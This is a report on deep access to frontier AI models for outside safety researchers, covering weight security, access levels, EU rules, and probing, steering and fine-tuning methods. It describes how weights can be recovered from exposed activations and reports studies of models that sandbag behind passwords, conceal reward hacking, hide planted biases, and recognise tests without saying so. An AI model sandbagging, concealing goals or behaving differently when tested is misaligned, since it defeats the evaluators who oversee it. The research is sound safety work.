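# Deep model access for outside safety researchers and the exposure of model weights

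## Model weights, levels of access and why outside researchers ask for more

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them on their own servers. Customers and most outside scientists send text through an interface and receive text in return. Many safety researchers want more access. Some want to read the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, or alter them to see what changes. Others need to train the model further, and a few want a copy on their own machines. All of these requests bring outsiders closer to the model's weights, the learned values that determine how it behaves, and a company cannot recall weights that have leaked. Whoever arranges such access has to decide what the study needs and how much exposure it justifies.

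The file consists of weights, also known as parameters. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND, defines them as everything a model learns from training on very large datasets, and counts them among the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

### The numbers inside one small layer

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and passes them through a long stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results. Take the last layer of a toy model that has only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", and four weights:

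| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the layer receives the numbers 2 and 1 for some prompt. These numbers are activations, which change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. The score for "yes" is 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the score for "no" is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Researchers call these scores logits. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 73% for "yes" and 27% for "no". The natural logarithms of those probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31, are the log-probabilities. A chat window shows only the word "yes".

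Somebody who can change activations while the model runs can steer it without changing the weights. Changing the 2 to −2 makes the scores −1.5 and −0.5, so "no" rather than "yes" now has the 73% probability. Changing the second activation would not affect the probabilities, because both tokens give it the same weight. Gradients provide this information before any activation is changed. The gradient of the log-probability of "yes" is about 0.13 for the first activation and zero for the second, so a small change to the first affects the output slightly and a change to the second does not affect it.

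Weights have gradients too, and fine-tuning uses them. A researcher might take one training example whose right answer is "yes" and move each weight by a tenth of its gradient. The "yes" row becomes 1.05 and 0.53, the "no" row becomes 0.45 and 0.47, and the probability of "yes" rises from 73% to 78%. Fine-tuning repeats this step over many examples. If the researcher saves the four new numbers, they form a new checkpoint, which is also a fine-tuned variant because it started from an existing model. Developers also save checkpoints during the original training, and researchers need those for some studies of when a behaviour appeared.

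A larger, hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB) and fits on a portable drive. The model passes vectors of 10,000 numbers between its layers. At two bytes a number, each vector takes up 20 kilobytes, so a researcher could save fifty million of them before they took up as much space as the model. Fine-tuning can take up far more space, because each full fine-tuned variant is another terabyte. A project that saves ten variants has made ten more files worth stealing. Some methods instead train only a small add-on file, which is useless without the original weights.

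### Using the weights and holding them

A company can replace a leaked password or close a customer's account, but it has no comparable remedy for copied weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer, and nothing the developer does to its own copy affects the stolen one. The thief can fine-tune away the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and the company has no log of how the copy is used. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) discusses models that developers share on purpose, but two of its observations apply equally to theft: a donor cannot take information back, and recipients can easily pass it on. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but this happens too slowly to help much if the danger lies in what the model can do in its first year.

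Shevlane's central idea was that weights are both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let researchers use the weights without giving them a copy. In the toy example, reading the activations, steering and taking a fine-tuning step all require a machine with the weights loaded, but the researcher does not need to own that machine or have the file. The researcher can send instructions to a computer the developer controls, and the developer can log the requests, cap how much data comes back and end access when the study ends. If the researcher holds the weights, the developer depends on a contract and on the researcher's own security.

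Shevlane considered a middle option in which the model is on the user's hardware but resists tampering, for instance because the weights work only with a secret key. He called this "an uphill struggle".

Someone who can only use a model may also be able to work out its weights. Suppose an interface returns the raw numbers on both sides of the toy layer. Input (2, 1) gives scores (2.5, 1.5). Another prompt gives input (0, 1) and scores (0.5, 0.5), which are the weights in the second column. Subtracting them from the first pair of scores and dividing by 2 gives the first column, 1.0 and 0.5. Two observations are enough to reveal all four weights. In the trillion-parameter model, a matrix that turns one 10,000-number vector into another contains 100 million weights, and the same method would take about 10,000 independent observations, or about 400 megabytes of output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues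 (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite published attacks that use log-probabilities to work out a model's internal dimensions, and warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover parameters. They think an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers reduces the risk, which is true if the developer chooses carefully which numbers it returns.

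### Where structured access came from

In the early 2020s the debate about risky models was mostly about which results, code and weights a laboratory should publish. Shevlane thought this was the wrong question for a technology with many uses, because a recipient who knows enough to use a model at all can use it for anything. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone determined enough could find a substitute online.

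OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 was closer to what Shevlane wanted. The company kept the model on its servers, approved users and applications, and could change the rules later. Shevlane called such arrangements structured access. They combine controls on how people use a model with controls that stop them from modifying or rebuilding it. He already thought they could support scientific research. An outside researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer could run it on the private model and return only the results. Alternatively, the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they kept certain details confidential. He left open whether researchers could see individual neurons or only whole layers without learning enough to rebuild the model.

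In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked how much access a given study needs at minimum. They coded 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Twenty-six of the 37 papers by company researchers studied only models their authors had internal access to, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open models and five used a commercial interface. The sample leans towards industry because the search began with the publications of five AI companies and then followed citations, but the contrast is too large for that to account for all of it. Seven interviewees, all primarily academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on. Some gave up research questions about abilities that only the largest models had at the time.

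Their remedy was a "research API", an application programming interface built for scientists. Its core features would be better information about the model, access to logits and sampling methods, old versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of related models to compare. The core features did not include reading or changing activations. Yet the same interviewees said interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, needs the deepest access of any field, and they disagreed about whether any interface could provide it without revealing the model's design.

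### Black box, white box and the levels AL1 to AL3

People in the field sort access by colour. With black-box access a researcher sees only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities or the ability to fine-tune on one's own data. White-box access opens all the internals to inspection and change. Charnock and colleagues found these labels too coarse to describe an evaluator's position, because an evaluator with deep access may know nothing about the training data or may have only a week. They therefore separate model access from information and from time, and then bundle the three into access levels:

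| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, written reasoning, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, summary of internal tests, safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
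| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, the filters themselves | Adds breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

One kind of access does not make up for another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, can be very hard to find from a model's outputs, even for someone who has the whole training set. White-box tools also take time to use, and Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

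The levels need some care in use. Their authors designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an interpretability project may want AL3's activations and have no use for its training-data breakdown. The colours and the levels also disagree on one point that matters a good deal here. In their general classification, Charnock and colleagues count viewing a model's inner activations as grey-box access, but the AL2 package, which they describe as grey-box, leaves activations out until AL3. A researcher who is promised "grey-box access" should ask for the items by name. Nor does any level include a copy of the weights. Even AL3 describes depth of use, and a developer could in principle deliver all of it from its own servers or in a supervised room. (The similar-looking AAL-1 to AAL-4 of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are something else: they grade how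 much confidence an audit of a company deserves.)

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues believed that companies could provide AL2 and that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access. Company practice has been changing since then, but in April the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, still told European regulators that evaluators typically work through black-box interfaces and cannot examine activations, gradients or weights. This limits testing because black-box results depend heavily on which prompts the tester tries, and methods that use deeper access have exposed behaviour in open models that prompting missed.

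### Two duties in one European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a tension between access and security. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by independent experts, is for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. It does not list Meta.

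In Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code, signatories promise internal and outside evaluation teams "adequate" access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. The list does not include weights. The same paragraph requires the company to consider the security risk of deeper access and to protect against it. A company that judges activations unnecessary for a given test can therefore decline to provide them and still claim to comply. Commentators, including Charnock and colleagues, usually describe the Code as requiring "appropriate" access, and the AL levels follow the Code's definition of that word, which ranges from best practice through the state of the art to methods beyond it.

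The other duty, in Appendix 4, is to protect unreleased weights. Signatories keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored, encrypt the files in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They authorise only the people and software that need access and recheck those permissions at least every six months. They review any software that touches the weights, harden it with measures such as limits on output, and limit the number of people who can reach the weights by a less protected path. They run background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain the weights, and the promise of access to outside evaluators is expressly subject to that rule. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers the model behind a public chatbot. It does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights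 anyone can download.

For the trillion-parameter model, the two duties conflict less than they first seem to. An evaluator who works through a reviewed, rate-limited interface adds an authorised account and perhaps some new software to inspect. Sending the evaluator the terabyte of weights adds an entry to the register, a second site to guard and people the company does not employ. The Code does not forbid this, but the security appendices make it burdensome. They do not specify how much extra exposure a better test justifies, so each company decides for itself.

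The Code gives independent researchers much less than it gives evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation before release, except for models similar to ones already judged safe and where a company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the least safeguarded one, along with the written reasoning where it exists. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. This part of the Code does not mention activations or gradients. It mentions independent researchers once, alongside bug bounties and user feedback, in a list of examples of how a company might monitor its model after release. Signatories must take these examples into account but do not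 have to give researchers access. An academic who wants to study a model's internals can apply to be an evaluator, under criteria the company writes, or ask the company to grant access voluntarily.

Binding law gives the regulator deeper access. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and its internal state while it runs, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's access where a confidential evaluation requires it. This protects the evaluation but removes a record that a security team would want after a leak, so security depends more on the protocols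 that the Commission's appointed experts must maintain. An outside researcher can benefit from these powers only as one of those experts. The Commission appoints them through calls for applications, its scientific panel or public procurement, and when judging independence it looks at contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. A recent access agreement with a developer may therefore count against a researcher.

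## What interpretability studies need from a model

A researcher who applies for access has to list the operations the study will run, and the term "interpretability" is too broad to identify them. Bucknall and Trager treated reading a model's internals and changing them as separate permissions. They divided each into access to activations, access to parameters and the right to run custom code inside the model, and they included gradients among the things that can be read. Interpretability methods vary considerably in how many of these permissions they use, and few need a copy of the weights.

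### Reading and changing activations

The lightest method is the probe, a small classifier that looks for one concept in a model's activations. To build one, a researcher usually starts with two sets of prompts that differ mainly in that concept, runs the model on both, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and multiplying a new prompt's activations by it gives a score. In the toy layer of the previous section, suppose that test questions produce activations around (2, 1) and ordinary requests around (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new prompt with activations (1.6, 1) then scores 1.6. That is closer to the test questions' 2 than to the ordinary requests' 0, so the probe labels the prompt a test.

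In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained 480 probes to distinguish test prompts from real use in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published. They trained one probe for each of six prompt sets at each of the model's 80 layers, then kept the best layer for each set. For the four strongest probes, that layer was 23 or 24. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the probe they used from then on scores the test prompt higher about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for ranking by prompt length alone. All their experiments took about 40 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. Researchers could repeat the work on a closed model without the weight file, but they would need a free choice of layers, because nobody knows which layers work best until the probes have been trained.

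Patching, like steering, changes activations while the model runs. The researcher copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it does, that activation carries the relevant information. Both methods need many repeated runs and an interface that lets researchers change activations as well as read them. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on the model, shows why. Anthropic's researchers steered at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, because stronger steering made the outputs degenerate. They also steered with random vectors to measure how much of any effect came from the disturbance alone. An outsider whose interface offered only a few ready-made vectors could not run that control unless the developer had included random ones.

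### Dictionaries, circuits and weights

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of "features". Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Training the autoencoder requires activations from a very large body of text, so the researcher either exports them in bulk or trains the dictionary where the model runs. Anthropic trained its dictionary for Mythos Preview on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

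Outsiders who work on open models often skip training a dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues used a ready-made one for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire, an interpretability company. That shortcut does not work for closed models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that features are generally not comparable between the dictionaries of different models, so each model needs its own. A developer could avoid a bulk export by letting outsiders use the dictionary it already has, but they would have to accept its choice of layer and training text.

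Anthropic's newest tool for reading activations, the "activation verbaliser", is harder to share. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary sentences. Anthropic made the one for Mythos Preview by further training an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so the verbaliser is a full frontier model and needs the same protection as the model it reads. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, and Anthropic's researchers trust a theme only when the descriptions mention it consistently, preferably at several points in the text.

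Tracing a circuit means working out which internal steps lead from a prompt to a particular output. Trying every possible patch would take too many runs, so researchers use gradients to draw up a shortlist. Multiplying an activation's gradient by a proposed change to that activation gives an estimate of the change's effect. In the toy model, the gradient of the log-probability of "yes" was about 0.13 for the first activation, so changing that activation from 2 to −2 should lower the log-probability by about 0.54. The real drop is 1.0, from −0.31 to −1.31. The estimate picks out the right activation but is about half the real effect, so careful researchers check it by making the change and rerunning the model. Anthropic used gradients this way to find which dictionary features had influenced an output. Circuit tracing therefore needs everything that probing and steering need, plus gradients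 and enough knowledge of the architecture to tell which part feeds which.

Reading the weights directly can sometimes show how a model handles every possible prompt. In the toy layer, the weights in the second column are equal, so the second activation can never affect the choice between the two words. Real models have far too many layers to be read this simply. Some methods combine weights and activations. The "logit lens" multiplies the activations of a middle layer by the model's final matrix to see which token the model would output if it stopped there. "Fuzzing" adds random noise to the weights to see whether a hidden ability appears.

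A developer can also run weight analysis on its own machines, but whether outside researchers only use the weights or also obtain them depends entirely on what the code returns. A script that returns one summary figure for a matrix reveals very little. In the trillion-parameter model, a script that returns a whole matrix of 100 million weights reveals 100 megabytes of the model, so someone has to read each script to find out what it returns.

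| Method | What the host's machines do | What crosses to the researcher | Does the researcher need the weight file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Run prompts and save activations at chosen layers | Activations, or only scores if the host runs the probe | No |
| Steering and patching | Run prompts with some activations changed | Outputs; the researcher sends in vectors or code | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Run a very large body of text and train the dictionary | The dictionary, or only the features it finds | No |
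| Activation verbaliser | Fine-tune a language model to describe activations | Written descriptions | No, but the host gains a full fine-tuned variant to protect |
| Circuit tracing | Compute gradients, then rerun with changes | Gradients, outputs, details of the architecture | No |
| Weight analysis | Do arithmetic on the weights, or run altered copies | Results of scripts that the host has reviewed | Only if the host will not run the scripts, or the work is too exploratory to review |

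### What happened when researchers planted a problem and looked for it

The table shows what the methods require, but not whether they find more than prompting does. Researchers have tested this by planting a fault in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams, not all with the same access, then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AuditBench* that the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

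Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran a harder game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do when someone tests it. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless a password appeared in the prompt. Cedar underperformed on many tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and indenting the list of available tools with two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked its full ability. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to attract false accusations. The third, Yew, was the weak Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

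The blue team of three or four people had the weights of all five models throughout. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models and read activations, but not train them or use gradients. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It classified one model correctly, accused all three harmless models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, and it classified two models correctly. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a test raised its scores sharply across several tasks, and the team reversed its verdict. But the team stopped suspecting Oak, which it had rightly suspected before, because the fine-tuning it had time for did not improve Oak's hacking. A later trial with one correct hacking transcript raised Oak's score on hacking exercises by about 35 percentage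 points.

Taylor and colleagues offer some evidence that activations are useful. In the first phase, deception probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks, although nothing in its written answers looked suspicious. The blue team did not trust the probes, partly because they also fired on double negatives. The activations held a signal that the text did not, but the team could not tell it from noise in the time it had. The rules favoured the probes a little, since the red team could not train its models to defeat them directly. With only one blue team and two sandbagging models, the study is too small to estimate a success rate.

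The deeper tools that the researchers tried after the game did not change this much. The dictionary showed features for hedging and programming errors in Cedar and Oak, but a feature for refusing unethical requests also became more active during tests of the original Llama, which was not sandbagging. Fuzzing raised the best score by an average of 9% where a model was hiding ability and 4% where it was not, a difference too small to support an accusation of sandbagging. Inspecting the weight files for their origins might well have exposed Yew's useless layers, but the rules forbade it because a real evaluator would not have a published original for comparison.

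Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the same game many times. Their benchmark, AuditBench, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All then received milder or stronger training not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and a classifier checked whether any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

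With chat alone the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked without activations:

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling | Has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

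In each case, a helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs for the agent. With the same three permissions but no helper, the agent did no better than with chat alone, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

The tools that read or changed activations did less well. On the easiest group of models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated them. The tools did better in some individual cases. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the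 dictionary and 14 with a verbaliser-like tool, though two of the helper-driven text tools reached 15.

AuditBench is therefore evidence that a company can help outsiders a lot without releasing any activations. But it probably overstates the text tools' lead. Text completion did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and prompting for raw text tends to elicit such documents. The target models are also narrow fine-tunes, whose changes may be easier to find than faults that emerge in ordinary training. On the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and then had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A better agent, or a patient person, might also get more out of noisy activation data than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In one set of cases, the dictionary showed features about the format of competitive programming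 problems, a direct clue to the model's cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking about puzzles.

A standard chat window offers none of the three text controls that performed best, so a researcher should ask for them by name. Prefilling can draw out answers that a model would otherwise avoid, so a company may want to vet the people who get it. These controls expose the weights hardly more than an ordinary customer's account does.

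The sandbagging experiment of Nguyen and colleagues is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because their model underperformed only when a prompt told it to. They told Llama to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost 43 points, and steering with dictionary features recovered at most 25%. One of the more effective features represented Japanese emoticons, which suggests that some of the recovery had nothing to do with sandbagging. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model it was in real use recovered 83%, bringing accuracy to about 51%. It is not surprising that one prompt could undo the effect of another. Cedar, whose underperformance came from training, did not respond to prompts in this way.

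### Models that can tell when they are being tested

Experiments with planted faults do not address evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better in the test, and a tester who sees only outputs will not know. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites this problem to argue that outside evaluators need access to activations and steering. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies and would benefit from such access, so its evidence deserves close scrutiny.

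Its most striking figures come from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that the model hides, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The baselines differ so much that the experiments must have used different material, but both effects are in the direction the argument predicts. The work required the raw reasoning and the ability to edit it and let the model continue, but not activations. A company can provide this access without revealing any of the model's internal numbers.

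Anthropic's researchers needed activations to find most signs that Claude Mythos Preview had recognised a test. They looked for these signs in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, after removing those that mentioned testing openly. Of the remaining turns, 7.6% showed some recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, reports from its chart that 6.5% showed it only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Apollo Research compares the 6.5% with the 0.8%. Including the overlap on both sides gives 6.8% against 1.1%, still a ratio of about six to one.

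Apollo Research attributes these figures to probes together with the activation verbaliser, but according to the system card, the percentages come from the verbaliser. Anthropic found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly related to what the verbaliser showed. The verbaliser reads the activations at a single position in each turn, the colon before the model's reply. In the trillion-parameter model that would be about 20 kilobytes a turn, but an outsider repeating the measurement would also need a fine-tuned variant of the model to read them. A probe would take far fewer resources, but on this evidence it would not have given the same result.

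The 7.6% is also a rough estimate, because a further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous and the verbaliser can produce false descriptions. In a control, the same method found recognition in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic, or 0.3%, so the verbaliser does not report recognition indiscriminately. Coding sessions are calmer than the simulated conversations, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. About 29% of the simulated conversations showed unspoken recognition in at least one turn.

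Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, and Anthropic used steering to check whether it does. Its researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one in which an agent realises it is being tested and one in which it does not, and used the difference to steer the model away from recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted help with something harmful. The effect on deception was small, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier Claude models without steering. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the numbers may not match the released model. Apollo Research fairly summarises the result as "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior".

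Of the two experiments on behaviour, the one on o3 found the clearer effect and needed only editable text. Activations are still needed, because editing the reasoning can remove only what the model wrote down, and in Mythos Preview about 86% of the turns with signs of recognition had none in the text. UK AI Security Institute results quoted in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* suggest that the written signs may be getting rarer. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them is not a rate of concealment. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words.

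Based on this, Apollo Research makes three requests. Evaluators should get, at a minimum, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and versions with fewer safeguards. They should be able to steer the model wherever the company itself steers against test awareness. In general, they should get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company shows that evaluators can do equally good work without it. The best argument for the third request is that everything known about unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic examining its own model. Anthropic could let an outsider check these findings without releasing any weights by running the outsider's prompts through its own verbaliser and steering vectors. The outsider would still depend on Anthropic's instruments, which is why being able to submit their own vectors matters.

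### Whether open-weight models are enough

Nearly all the outside work in this section used models that anyone can download. AuditBench, both sandbagging models in the UK game and the probes of Nguyen and colleagues are all based on Llama 3.3 70B. One can fairly object that outsiders should keep using public models, since studying them adds no exposure.

The objection holds for methods. Researchers can learn on Llama that probes fire on double negatives or that an agent needs help to use a text tool, and those lessons should apply to a closed model. Some findings about test material probably carry over too. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their probe over four published sets of deception tests, it marked every prompt in one set as test-like, 94% in a second and 81% in a third. In the fourth, which contained short, realistic situations, it marked 37%. Companies that use the same prompts on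 closed models have reason to worry, although the measurement was made on Llama.

Researchers can also train open models to show the behaviour they want to study. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's attempt to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness. Hua was working on something similar at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Hua's team did not have access to Anthropic's model, and it trained its own models to act differently in evaluations and studied those.

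Some interpretability tools and findings do not carry over from one model to another. A direction that marks deception in Llama cannot be used on another model's activations, dictionaries have to be retrained, and even the right comparison text can differ. The blue team in the UK game wrongly suspected one harmless model because its probe scores looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations, and a larger set removed the effect. Most importantly, a study of Llama cannot show whether Mythos Preview recognises a test. It also cannot show where Mythos Preview's behaviours came from, since that requires checkpoints from the model's own training. Anthropic found that some of Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions became more common in the later stages of training, while many were already present in the base model.

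Open-weight models also lag behind the most capable models. *Open-weight models*, a page of comparisons by the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open-weight model on its index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, the lag was about seven months. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months on its combined index of general ability. These estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure is probably more relevant to safety researchers, who need to know how a model behaves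 in situations it has not met.

A half-year lag between closed and open models is short for developing a method. By October 2026 an outsider could study an open model about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been in March or April. But the lag is too long for checking whether a newly released model is safe, because the model will have been in use for months before an open equivalent exists, and the equivalent will have been trained differently.

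Open and closed models suit different stages of one project. A team can build its probe on an open model, find out which text the probe gets wrong, and work out how many prompts it needs. The team then has to refit the probe on the closed model. Refitting requires activations from a few layers for a fixed list of prompts, and the developer can read that list before anything runs.

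## What fine-tuning and capability-elicitation studies need

Refitting a probe leaves the closed model unchanged, but many safety studies have to change the model, for four main reasons. Some researchers want to draw out abilities that a model has but does not show, which is called capability elicitation. Others test whether a safeguard survives an attempt to train it away. Researchers also build deliberately flawed models, such as Cedar and Oak in the UK AI Security Institute's game, to test whether a detection method works. And some retrain copies of a model from different points in its development to see how training shaped its behaviour. These studies need different degrees of control over training, and most leave new checkpoints on somebody's servers.

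### Helpful-only variants

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who asks such a model to plan a cyberattack and gets a refusal learns little about whether it could have planned one. A helpful-only variant is a version of the model without these refusals. The developer can make one by saving a checkpoint before refusal training or by training the refusals away afterwards. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only variants in AL1, their lowest access level, because the evaluator only has to query them.

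A helpful-only variant removes refusal as a cause of poor scores, but other causes can remain. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models not to refuse, and the scores did not rise. Cedar and Oak had never refused anything, but gave the wrong answers that a weaker model would give. An evaluator who suspects this kind of underperformance has to train the model on the task itself.

### Four forms of training access

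The simplest form of fine-tuning access is a company-run service with a fixed objective. The researcher uploads examples, and the service trains the model to make the words in them more probable. This is enough to train a model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. It would also have been enough to build Oak, which learned from the words that the weaker model produced. But commercial services screen training data for harmful content, and testing whether safeguards survive harmful training requires such content. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning for evaluators.

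The second form lets the researcher write the loss function, the formula that training minimizes. The red team needed this for Cedar, which learned to match the weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the weaker model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, this training pushes Cedar towards 60 and 40, while the fixed objective uses only the word that came up. Taylor and colleagues found that matching the probabilities helped Cedar's underperformance spread to tasks it had not trained on.

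In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program called a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI offered this for o4-mini with graders that customers wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. The method suits tasks where a researcher can check an answer but could not have written one.

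With full write access, the researcher can run any code that changes the weights, such as code that adds noise, deletes some of the weights, inserts layers like the useless ones in Yew, or tests new training algorithms. The researcher can do this without a copy of the weights if the host provides "de facto white-box" access, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes as letting an evaluator run arbitrary processes on a model. The host then has to run code it did not write.

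| Form of access | What the researcher supplies | Studies it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Company-run service with a fixed objective | Training examples | Elicitation from correct answers; teaching a model false beliefs; simple planted faults |
| Custom loss function | Examples and the formula to minimise | Imitating another model's probabilities; most methods for erasing knowledge |
| Reinforcement learning with the researcher's grader | Tasks and a scoring program | Elicitation on tasks that are easier to check than to solve; how rewards produce cheating |
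| Full write access | Any code that changes weights | All of the above, plus noise, pruning, merging models and new training methods |

Outsiders are losing the commercial versions of these services. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. The page also lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned version of o4-mini. Microsoft is giving current customers more time to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), but both models date from 2024. A researcher who wants to fine-tune one of OpenAI's newest models will probably have to negotiate for access.

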